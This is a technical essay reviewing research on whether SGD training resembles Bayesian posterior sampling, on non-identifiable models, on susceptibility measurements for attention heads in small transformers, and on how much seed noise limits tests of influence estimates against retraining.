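There is some theoretical reason to expect trained parameters to somewhat resemble samples from a posterior. Gradient descent uses random batches of examples, so its steps are noisy and the parameters keep moving even near a minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a constant learning rate, the parameters settle into a stable distribution around an optimum, and that suitable settings can bring this distribution close to a posterior. According to *A Bayesian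 Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be closer still if the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, because training would then follow the same equation as Langevin dynamics, a standard method of sampling from a posterior.

The network with two weights in series shows why that condition is hard to meet. For every training example, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of (b, a), which is at right angles to the curve of best fits. Noise from the choice of examples therefore pushes the parameters across the curve but not, to first order in the step size, along it. Langevin dynamics adds noise in both directions. The assumption of equal noise therefore fails along the curve, which is the direction that makes the model singular.

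The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For a series of standard networks and datasets, it estimated how often training to zero error produces a given function, and compared that frequency with the function's posterior probability, also conditional on zero error. The two correlated well, and the choice of optimiser had a second-order effect. Because the study compared functions, it does not show whether training and the posterior also match on the different internal arrangements that can compute the same function.

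In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six input numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstructs all six. The network assigns each input a vector in the plane. In one solution, five of these vectors form a regular pentagon and the sixth input goes unused, while in another all six form a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7), because it fixes three more parameters. The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training examples, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700.

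Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at solutions from the same family, and the estimated learning coefficient rose as the loss dropped. So the solutions that matter to the posterior also matter to training. But Chen and colleagues never observed training move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior can shift its probability directly to a distant solution, while a training run has to pass through the parameter settings in between, where the loss may be high. They therefore propose only that each transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior, and accept that some transitions in the posterior may have no counterpart in training.

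*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes a related difference between training with and without noise. Given unlimited time, Langevin dynamics with any amount of random noise reaches its equilibrium distribution from any starting point, whereas gradient descent without noise can stay near a poor solution forever. Reducing the noise to zero after reaching equilibrium may therefore not give the same result as training without noise from the beginning.

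Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier with various settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy. Training therefore seems able to favour solutions with more room, as the posterior does. But the ordinary posterior contains no learning rate, so its formula alone cannot explain why the settings mattered. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) includes the learning rate and batch size by treating the first divided by the second as a temperature, and a high temperature flattens the posterior. This again relies on assumptions about the noise, namely that batches are small and that the noise varies slowly with the parameters.

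On this evidence, the free energy is a reasonable guide to which solutions training tends to reach. The odds of 140,000 to 1 do not mean that only one run in 140,000 will end at A. A network that has already settled at A may stay there after the data change, even if the posterior has switched to B.

### What the data leave undetermined

More data will settle the choice between A and B because their losses differ, but no amount of data will distinguish two parameter settings that predict exactly the same data. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2018), in *The geometry of sloppiness*, call such settings equivalent, and a model that has them is non-identifiable. In one of their examples, a person picks one of two biased coins at random, tosses it four times and counts the heads. The parameters are the probability of picking the first coin and the bias of each coin. Swapping the coins' names changes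 the parameters but not the distribution of heads. If the coins have the same bias, the probability of picking the first one can also take any value without changing that distribution, so the amount of freedom in the parameters depends on the true distribution, as it does in Carroll's network.

Exchanging names is harmless, but training data can also fail to settle more important matters, which researchers call underspecification. Wang and Murfet use a task in which a network classifies strings of brackets. A network that checks for correct nesting and one that just counts the two kinds of bracket both score perfectly on the training data. New inputs could reveal the difference, because only the counting network would accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. Two models can also agree closely on every input and still differ internally.

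Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove this for a broad class of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. Such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers f(x), the embedding, and has another list g(y), the unembedding, for each label or token y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

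If two models give exactly the same probabilities, their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the embeddings and unembeddings vary in all M dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition easily because they have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

Two models can assign nearly equal probabilities without having nearly equivalent embeddings, if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first. For example, two classifiers might both give the label "cat" a probability of 0.9998 for a photograph, while one gives "dog" 0.00019 and "lorry" 0.00001 and the other reverses these two figures. The divergence for this photograph is only about 0.0005, because the labels that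 differ are so improbable. But the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "lorry" is f(x) · (g(dog) − g(lorry)), which has opposite signs in the two models, so the photograph's embedding lies towards "dog" in one and towards "lorry" in the other.

Nielsen and colleagues use this in their proof. They take a model whose unembeddings all have the same length ρ and build a second one by permuting the labels, so that each input still lies closest to its correct label but the labels have different neighbours. As ρ grows, both models assign the correct label a probability near 1 and the divergence between them approaches zero, while their embeddings stay as different as before. In their simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the embeddings, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001. So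 when each input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still represent the inputs in unrelated ways.

Trained networks can show a similar rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues twice trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings. The cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. This is evidence that models with similar losses can have different representations, but the divergence between the two models' distributions was about 1.1, so the distributions were not nearly equal. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions may also encourage such rearrangements.

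Two models do have similar representations when their predictions are close even for unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that compares how the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and across labels, after rescaling. It counts a discrepancy on an unlikely label as fully as one on a likely label. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where a dissimilarity of 0 means they match up to rotation and rescaling. For this bound to hold, the models must also satisfy a somewhat stronger condition on how their embeddings and unembeddings vary.

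The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for 1,000. The two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart, above both thresholds. In practice, the relation may be less fragile than the bound suggests. On an artificial classification task, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from up to 20 random starting points at each of several widths between 16 and 256 units. The wider networks were closer to one another in the stricter distance and had more similar representations, even where the bound gave no guarantee. All these results concern the final embedding and the unembedding. For earlier layers, including the attention heads that form an induction circuit, the problem remains open even when the probabilities are exactly equal.

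## How can the response of one part of a network be measured?

When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the data do not determine where the parameters will move. The posterior average of an observable still changes at a definite rate as the data change, because it averages over all of those settings. Baker and colleagues measure this rate, called the susceptibility, for single attention heads. The term comes from physics, where it describes how a material's magnetisation changes when someone applies a weak magnetic field. Here the network corresponds to the material and the change in the data corresponds to the field.

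### From a derivative to a covariance

Let q_h be a path of data distributions that starts at q_0 = q, let L_h be the loss on q_h, and let π be the prior. The path may be a mixture, or it may follow a physical quantity, as in the work of Hitchcock and colleagues. The posterior is

p_h(w) = exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and nβ sets how strongly the posterior favours a low loss. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of an observable φ under p_h. The susceptibility is

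χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0

The factor 1/nβ is a convention that simplifies the next formula, and the actual rate of change is nβχ.

To find the derivative, write the average as N(h)/Z(h), where N(h) is the integral of φ(w) exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w). Let ΔL(w) be the rate at which the loss at w changes with h, which for a mixture is L_q′(w) − L_q(w). Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w), so N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. The quotient rule then gives

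d⟨φ⟩/dh = N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z) = −nβ (⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL under the original posterior. Hence

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Wang and colleagues explain the result using parameter settings sampled from the posterior. Changing the data multiplies the weight of each sample by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). Samples whose loss rises more than average lose weight, and the others gain it. The average of φ goes up if the samples that gain weight tend to have a high φ, and doesn't change if φ and ΔL are uncorrelated.

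Everything on the right-hand side of the formula refers to the original data. This means one can sample the original posterior once, evaluate each sample's loss on computer code, legal text or any other probe, and obtain the response to each probe without training a network on any mixture. The result describes the posterior, and it applies to a retrained network only to the extent that training behaves like sampling.

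The formula also accounts for the steep response near a switch between two solutions A and B. If φ is 1 at B and 0 at A, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. This factor made the response in the earlier example so large when A and B were equally probable.

### Agreement with the influence function

Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss on the original data is aw²/2, the loss on the probe data is a(w − 1)²/2, and the observable is w itself. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(nβa). The difference between the losses is ΔL = a/2 − aw, so

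Cov(w, ΔL) = −a · 1/(nβa) = −1/nβ

This gives χ = 1/(nβ) and a rate of nβχ = 1. Minimising the mixed loss directly gives the same rate, since its derivative is aw − ah and its minimum is therefore at w = h. The curvature a cancels in both calculations because a sharper loss narrows the posterior and strengthens the pull of the probe data in the same proportion.

The same argument works with many parameters when the fit is well determined. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution around w* with covariance matrix (nβH)⁻¹. A small displacement u changes φ by about ∇φ(w*)ᵀu and ΔL by about ∇ΔL(w*)ᵀu. Putting these into the covariance gives

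nβχ ≈ −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇[L_q′ − L_q](w*)

This is the classical influence formula for an observable. The approximation improves as nβ grows and the posterior narrows. The covariance contains no inverse Hessian, so it remains meaningful where H has zero eigenvalues.

If φ is the loss on a test example and the perturbation gives extra weight to one training example, the covariance becomes a Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues (2025) apply to neural networks. As Wang and colleagues write it, giving training example m a weight ρ_m in the average loss changes the posterior average at the rate

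∂⟨φ⟩/∂ρ_m = −β Cov(φ, ℓ_m)

where ℓ_m is the loss on that example. A training example thus lowers the test loss if the parameter changes that reduce one loss also tend to reduce the other. (Mixing in more of example m takes weight away from all the others, so for a mixture one replaces ℓ_m with ℓ_m − L_n.) Bayesian influence functions are therefore susceptibilities with a particular choice of observable. Baker and colleagues make a different choice and tie the observable to a part of the network.

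A posterior average can respond even when the best fit does not move. Keep the original loss aw²/2, but let the probe loss be bw²/2. Both have their minimum at w = 0, so the influence function is zero for every observable. If b is larger than a, however, the probe data constrain w more tightly and the posterior narrows. The average of the original loss then changes at the rate

−(b − a)/(2a·nβ)

This matters because Baker and colleagues use the loss as their observable, and its gradient is zero at a minimum. Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient as the average rise in loss around a solution, multiplied by nβ. This kind of susceptibility is therefore closely related to how fast the learning coefficient changes with the data. It measures how the new data change the shape of the loss around the trained network, which the influence function does not capture to first order.

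### Sampling one head at a time

Sampling the whole posterior of a neural network is not feasible, and researchers usually want to know about one trained network rather than about every possible solution. Baker and colleagues therefore sample, as Lau and colleagues do, from a posterior confined near the trained parameters w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The sampling uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters against that gradient, pulls them slightly towards w*, and adds random noise. The parameter values it visits serve as approximate samples.

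The pull towards w* affects the answer. In the one-parameter example it changes the posterior variance to 1/(nβa + γ), and the rate of response falls from 1 to

nβa / (nβa + γ)

Baker and colleagues set γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which multiplies the response of a parameter with curvature a by a/(a + 10). A parameter with curvature 10 responds at half the original rate, and one with curvature 0.01 at about a thousandth of it. Localisation therefore damps the response most in the loosely constrained directions, where the classical formula predicts the largest movements. It also keeps the samples away from distant solutions, so the estimate cannot reflect a switch from one solution to another.

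For a single head, the observable is the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), as that head's weights vary. In practice this takes two rounds of sampling: one in which only the head's weights move, and one in which all the weights move. The estimate combines them:

χ̂ = −⟨φΔL⟩_head + ⟨φ⟩_head · ⟨ΔL⟩_all

The subscripts show which samples each average uses. Because the averages use different samples, this is not quite an ordinary covariance, which matters when interpreting the results.

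Replacing ΔL with ℓ_xy − L, where ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after context x, gives a per-token susceptibility. It measures how the head responds when that token in that context gets slightly more weight. The average of these values over a probe dataset should equal the response to the dataset as a whole. Baker and colleagues checked this using mixtures with 10% probe data, where the per-token average should be ten times the estimated response. Across heads and datasets, the best-fitting line had a slope of 9.79 and the correlation was 0.96.

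Per-token values help to explain why two heads respond differently to the same data. One head in the first layer had an unusually negative susceptibility to computer code. Much of its negative total came from the space character, which made up about 43,000 of the 163,000 sampled tokens. The head's average value for a space was −1.89, against −1.49 for the head next to it, and this accounted for about 17,000 of the 60,000 difference between their negative totals. A response near zero can also result from large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. For one head on general web pages, the positive values added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000.

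Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average and then interpret the sign of the result. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, as one would expect if the head helps to predict it. They call this expression. A positive value means that the same changes tend to make the token more probable, so the head presumably lowers its probability. They call this suppression. The sign can depend on context. In scientific papers, one head has positive values for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative values for "to" in the typesetting command for an arrow.

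So far, other ways of examining heads have not supported this interpretation. Baker and colleagues set the output of certain heads to zero and recorded how the loss on each token changed. In the four head and dataset combinations they plot, these changes had almost no correlation with the susceptibilities. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. But if a head helps to predict a token, removing it should usually make the token less probable, so some correlation would have been reassuring. The methods may disagree because removing a head is a drastic change that later layers can partly compensate for, while a susceptibility concerns small variations in the head's weights.

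### The response matrix of a small transformer

The experiment uses Baker and colleagues' three-million-parameter transformer with no feed-forward layers. They trained it on part of the Pile, with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They then sampled 20,000 tokens, with their contexts, from each of various sources, including computer code, patents, court opinions, mathematics problems and corporate emails. The per-token susceptibilities form a response matrix, with one row for each token in its context and one column for each attention head.

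Principal component analysis breaks such a matrix into patterns, called components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Each component gives every token a score and every head a loading. A token with a high score has raised values for the heads with positive loadings and lowered values for those with negative loadings. Baker and colleagues rescaled the columns so that every head had the same variance, then analysed the two layers separately.

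| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Tokens it separates | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from word starts and spaces | All heads load alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings from repeated sequences | Induction circuit against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets from other tokens | Includes known bracket-matching heads |

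Baker and colleagues associate the first component with word segmentation, which means finding where words begin and end in a stream of tokens. Their tokeniser splits many words into pieces ("wavelength" becomes "wa", "vel" and "ength"), so a model has to learn which pieces continue a word.

The second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Earlier work on the same network identified two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that pass them information about the previous and current tokens. These five heads have positive loadings, and the other eleven have negative ones. Tokens with strongly negative scores often end a repeated sequence, where a pair of tokens that rarely occur together has already appeared in the context. Baker and colleagues interpret the signs to mean that the circuit raises the probability of the repeated token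 while the other heads lower it, and that these roles are reversed for word endings.

The third component has a weaker connection to a known mechanism. Closing brackets have strongly negative scores, and earlier experiments had linked three of the five heads with positive loadings to bracket matching. A fourth seems to specialise in verb phrases and other patterns, and its role here is unclear.

Wang and Murfet invert a response matrix to find a change in the data that should produce a chosen response.

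### Can a component with under 2% of the variance be trusted?

A component that accounts for little of the variation can still separate tokens exactly. Suppose two heads have the following susceptibilities for four tokens: (10, 9), (9, 10), (−10, −9) and (−9, −10). The heads share almost all the variation, and the difference between them accounts for only 0.3% of it. Yet the sign of that difference divides the tokens into two pairs, the first and fourth, and the second and third. Random errors a tenth as large as the entries would be enough to obscure this division.

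Repetition is therefore better evidence than the share of variance. Baker and colleagues drew ten separate sets of tokens and found that the components varied little between them, so the components are unlikely to be an accident of which tokens were drawn. But all ten sets used the same sampled parameters, so an error in those parameters would recur in every set.

Baker and colleagues also trained three more networks with the same design and data but different random seeds, which provide a stronger test. The induction head was head 0 in one network and head 6 in another, while the third had two induction heads, 1 and 3. They report that the heads with positive loadings on the second component corresponded to the induction circuit in all four networks. There are 127 ways to divide a layer's eight heads into two groups, so four correct matches would be very unlikely by chance, even for the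 second layer alone.

They also analyzed each head's response to whole datasets at 29 points during training. The three largest components held 85.8%, 10.8% and 1.6% of the variance. The second component separated most of the ordinary second-layer heads from the other heads, and the two induction heads stood out in the third. This broadly agrees with the token-level result, but the check is only partly independent because a response to a dataset is an average of per-token responses.

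The dominant first component is harder to interpret because it may come partly from the estimator. The term ⟨φ⟩_head · ⟨ΔL⟩_all includes the average loss on a token when the sampler disturbs the whole network, which is the same for every head. A token whose prediction gets much worse under the disturbance will therefore tend to have a higher value in every column. An intact network predicts word endings and repeated sequences easily, so the disturbance can make those predictions much worse, while word starts are hard to predict anyway. This would produce the observed pattern. This explanation is a conjecture, and the network may still have learned to segment words. But if it is correct, the similar loadings do not show that every head takes part in segmentation. The second and third components depend on differences between heads, so this problem affects them less.

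### Tokens that draw similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed the common component before looking for structure. They computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, for 780,000 tokens in context from 13 parts of the Pile. This gave each token a row of numbers, one per head. They then rescaled the columns and subtracted each row's average, leaving only the differences between heads.

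They next linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar lists and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones. They measured this separation by conductance, the fraction of a group's total link weight that leads outside it, which is about 1 for a random set of tokens. The search starts from a random token, finds the best-separated group around it, removes that group, and repeats. It discards the dense central mass of tokens, which has no clear boundary.

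This produced 510 clusters, some with a few dozen members and others with thousands. The same token can appear in different clusters depending on its function. An asterisk that means multiplication is in different clusters from one that marks emphasis, and an opening bracket in f(x) is separate from one in a list of options such as (a) and (b). Clusters can also group different tokens that have the same function. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and people then reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

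Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data into modes, which are basic patterns in what follows what. Suppose that in two equally common kinds of document, a full stop precedes either a capitalised word or a new line. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in one kind and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. These numbers consist of an average pattern (0.5 and 0.5) and a contrast that adds 0.4 to one continuation and subtracts it from the other. A similar decomposition of a whole language gives many modes, and the list of susceptibilities for a token becomes

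χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

Here α labels a pattern in contexts and β a pattern in continuations. The coefficient s_αβ(xy) measures how much this pair of patterns accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The vector χ_αβ is the network's response to that pair, and χ̄ makes the average over the data zero.

Two tokens will therefore have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pattern to which the network does not respond. Nobody can compute all the modes of real text, so the theory offers a plausible explanation of the clusters but does not predict which ones should appear.

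Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to represent a model's internal activity with a small number of active features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature, one that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and weakly active on other clusters. This is moderate support for the clusters, since the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and an autoencoder can assign several features to one token, while the search assigns a token to at most one cluster.

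The clusters also remained better connected than random sets when Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched those models afresh, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger networks presumably respond to more patterns, though Gordon and colleagues suggest that noisier sampling and greater overlap between patterns may blur the boundaries between clusters.

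One can also follow the responses during training. According to Gordon and colleagues, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) did this for the three-million-parameter network by averaging the susceptibilities of all tokens of one type, such as repeated sequences or brackets. The averages started small and grew quickly as the network developed, as one would expect if responding to a pattern requires some internal structure that training has to build first.

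### Errors and costs of sampling

All these results depend on SGLD, whose accuracy is hard to check in a neural network. Wang and colleagues point out that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that never disappears, and that the usual proofs of convergence rest on assumptions that singular models probably violate. They also report a theorem by Elliott and Murfet (2026) that the estimated susceptibility converges to the true value as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. The size of the error for a finite dataset is unknown, and Gordon and colleagues set nβ to only 3 for Pythia-14M, which is far from the limit in the theorem.

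The number of samples is also small. Baker and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues both estimated per-token susceptibilities from four chains of 100 samples each. With 400 independent samples, an estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05 when the true value is zero. Successive SGLD samples resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Spacing out the samples and running several chains both help, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using several chains only partly solves the problem and that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

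The cost grows with the number of heads, because each head needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues estimate it as proportional to

m · C · (T + kF)

for m heads, C samples and k probe datasets, where T is the time for one training step and F the time to evaluate the network once. Measuring all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters cost them about $5,000 for a single saved version. Wang and colleagues did not have to sample each head separately for their reward model with nine billion parameters, because their observables were losses on test questions and one set of samples could serve for all of them. Even so, the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 processors.

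## Do predicted responses match what happens on retraining?

To check a predicted response, one can change the data, retrain the model and compare the observed change with the predicted one. But retraining on the same data with a different seed also changes the network, so one first needs to know by how much. If changing the data moves an observable no further than changing the seed does, a single retrained model is not enough to test the prediction.

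### Two runs on the same data

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. When only the starting values varied, two runs disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. When only tiny inconsistencies in a low-level software library varied, they disagreed on 10.5%. When all the sources varied at once, they disagreed on 10.7%.

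They then changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. These runs disagreed on 10.6% of the images. In one pair of runs, the accuracies after three passes through the data were 41% and 31%, though both ended near 90%. Training apparently amplifies any difference to about the same size, which would explain why the effects of the sources of randomness aren't additive. In linear models, the same one-bit change altered no test predictions.

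Removing one image from the training set changes the weights by much more than one bit during the first pass. Training with and without that image should therefore produce weights that differ about as much as those from two different seeds, even if both runs use the same seed. Fixing s in the map w = A(D, s) means that each dataset determines a single set of weights, but it does not keep the weights for similar datasets close together.

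Small changes to a network's weights affect the outcome of training most when they are made at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a 20-layer image classifier at a chosen point in training, perturbed the copy's weights once, and trained both networks on the same batches in the same order. They compared the final networks by the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. A barrier of zero suggests that both runs reached the same low-loss region. Changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones, a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

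Swapped hidden units can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to align the networks, but this did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations differed too. They conclude that the runs probably learned different functions, though a better alignment method might still find a match. They also found that the gap between runs did not grow exponentially, so it grew more slowly in practice than in the worst case allowed by Hardt and colleagues' analysis.

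Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found nearly the full spread of accuracies even when they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes. The two findings are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once. Also, two networks in the same loss valley can still disagree about individual images.

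Starting from a pre-trained model usually makes training more stable, which favours experiments that restart from a saved model. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model on one inference task, the version pre-trained for two million steps had larger barriers than the versions pre-trained for 20,000 or 200,000.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares Pythia models trained from scratch with five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of two seeds. The predictions first became more alike as the models all learned token frequencies. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged as the models began to use context, even though each model was getting better at predicting text. They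 then slowly converged again, starting around when induction heads formed. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

By the end of training, models with different seeds made similar predictions on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, their predictions were less alike than before training, when every model gave roughly equal probability to every token. This makes the effect of a changed fact harder to detect, because facts often depend on names and other rare words.

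Some observables are much less noisy. *Logic Before Language* (2026), for example, reports how similar each layer of a model is to every other layer, and this pattern of similarities had an average correlation above 0.99 between seeds. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point between runs, even though one prediction in ten changed.

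### Path dependence

Training is highly path-dependent if small differences along the way, especially early on, lead to lasting differences in the final model. This could happen if a feature learned early handles part of the task and leaves little pressure to learn an alternative. When path dependence is low, runs reach much the same result by different routes, perhaps because a better mechanism eventually replaces whatever the network learned first. The posterior calculations suit the low path dependence case, since a posterior does not depend on the order in which a network learned things.

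The same training runs can be path-dependent in one respect but not in another. Every transformer in Baker and colleagues' study had at least one induction head, but the head's position varied with the seed.

Comparisons between predictions and retraining also depend on whether runs vary gradually or fall into separate groups. Suppose 60% of runs end at solution B and the rest at A, and a change in the data raises B's share to 70%. An observable that equals 1 at B and 0 at A then rises by 0.1 on average. Its value in any single run is still 0 or 1, so a correct prediction of the average change would look wrong in every comparison of individual runs.

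### How much of the variance comes from the data?

Suppose we train models on several versions of the data, with several seeds for each. The variance of an observable φ splits into two parts:

Var(φ) = Var_D(E[φ | D]) + E_D(Var[φ | D])

The first part, σ²_data, is the variance of the averages for the different datasets. The second, σ²_seed, is the average variance among runs on the same dataset. The share of the variance due to the data is

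ρ = σ²_data / (σ²_data + σ²_seed)

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 in four conditions (amplified, attenuated, reverse and control), with five seeds each. The average shifts in a grammatical preference were 0.73, −0.43, −0.29 and 0.03, respectively, with standard deviations across seeds between 0.03 and 0.07. These figures give σ²_data ≈ 0.27 across conditions and σ²_seed ≈ 0.0027 across seeds, so about 99% of the variance came from the condition.

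The experiment's design favoured a high share, because all the runs started from the same pre-trained model and the conditions were meant to have different effects. For a small perturbation, the shift is proportional to the size of the change, so σ²_data is proportional to the square of that size. If the conditions had been a tenth as strong, with the same seed noise, σ²_data would have been about 0.0027, roughly the same as the seed variance, and the share would have been only about half.

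The share also depends on what is measured. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), preliminary training on artificial bracket sequences raised a three-billion-parameter model's average task score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds. In the same three pairs of runs, its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

How many runs does one need? Let the true shift be 0.3 and the seed standard deviation 0.5. With n runs in each of two conditions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.5√(2/n). For the true shift to be two standard errors from zero,

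0.3 ≥ 2 × 0.5 × √(2/n)

which requires n ≥ 2/0.09 ≈ 22.2, or 23 runs per condition. Even then, the estimated shift would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, and an 80% chance of reaching them takes about 45 runs per condition. In this example the data account for only 8% of the variance. A shift of 0.03 would need more than 2,000 runs per condition.

Using the same seed in both conditions reduces the number of runs needed if it makes their results correlate. With a correlation of 0.8 between paired runs, five pairs would be enough, instead of 23 runs per condition. But a shared seed would have helped little with Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, because changing a single bit already produced most of the spread.

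Few studies can train a large model this many times. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), comparisons of pre-training methods for models with billions of parameters rarely repeat a run with independent seeds. That study used three seeds for most of its own comparisons.

### What question does an influence estimate answer?

An influence function might fail to predict how deleting an example and retraining changes a neural network, either because the formula is wrong or because the effect may be too small and unstable for any formula to predict. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for both. They point to the familiar problems with the Hessian and with unfinished training, and they note that the effect of deleting one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

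Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions approximate the solution to a different problem from retraining. In this problem, the weight of one example changes and the trained network's parameters adjust, with penalties for moving away from their current values and for changing the network's current predictions. The problem has a definite solution close to the existing model. Damping, the usual practice of adding a positive number to the Hessian's eigenvalues so that it has an inverse, has a similar effect to these penalties. Like the pull towards w* in the sampling of susceptibilities, it limits movement in loosely constrained directions.

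In the network with two weights in series, the restricted adjustment is the short move from (1, 1) to the new curve of best fits. Retraining from another starting point might end far away on the same curve. The weights at both endpoints compute the same function, but if retraining reaches a solution that generalises differently, even a good estimate of the local adjustment can predict the new model's behaviour poorly.

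One could instead predict how the average over seeds, or the whole distribution of outcomes, responds to the data. Another approach, called unrolling, keeps the seed fixed and differentiates through the training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC (2025) is one example. Sindlinger and colleagues think unrolling promises a closer match with retraining, but they left it out of their tests because it is hard to scale to many queries.

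### Deleting the examples that the estimates select

Deleting thousands of examples at once can produce an effect well above the seed noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using transformers with 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain it and ranked the others by estimated influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same initial weights with the same data order. As a control, they removed the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

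They repeated this for five initialisations. In all 75 comparisons, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on held-out test sentences more than removing the random ones. The extra drop, averaged over the initialisations, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Compared with the original models, removing the sentences selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those selected for another lowered it by 0.3.

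This is strong evidence that the rankings contain causal information. However, Dai and colleagues interpret influence as the trained model's response to extra weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining. The experiment does not test whether the estimates predict the size of each drop. The largest drops also tended to occur for phenomena the original models had not learned robustly, such as one on which they scored only 31%.

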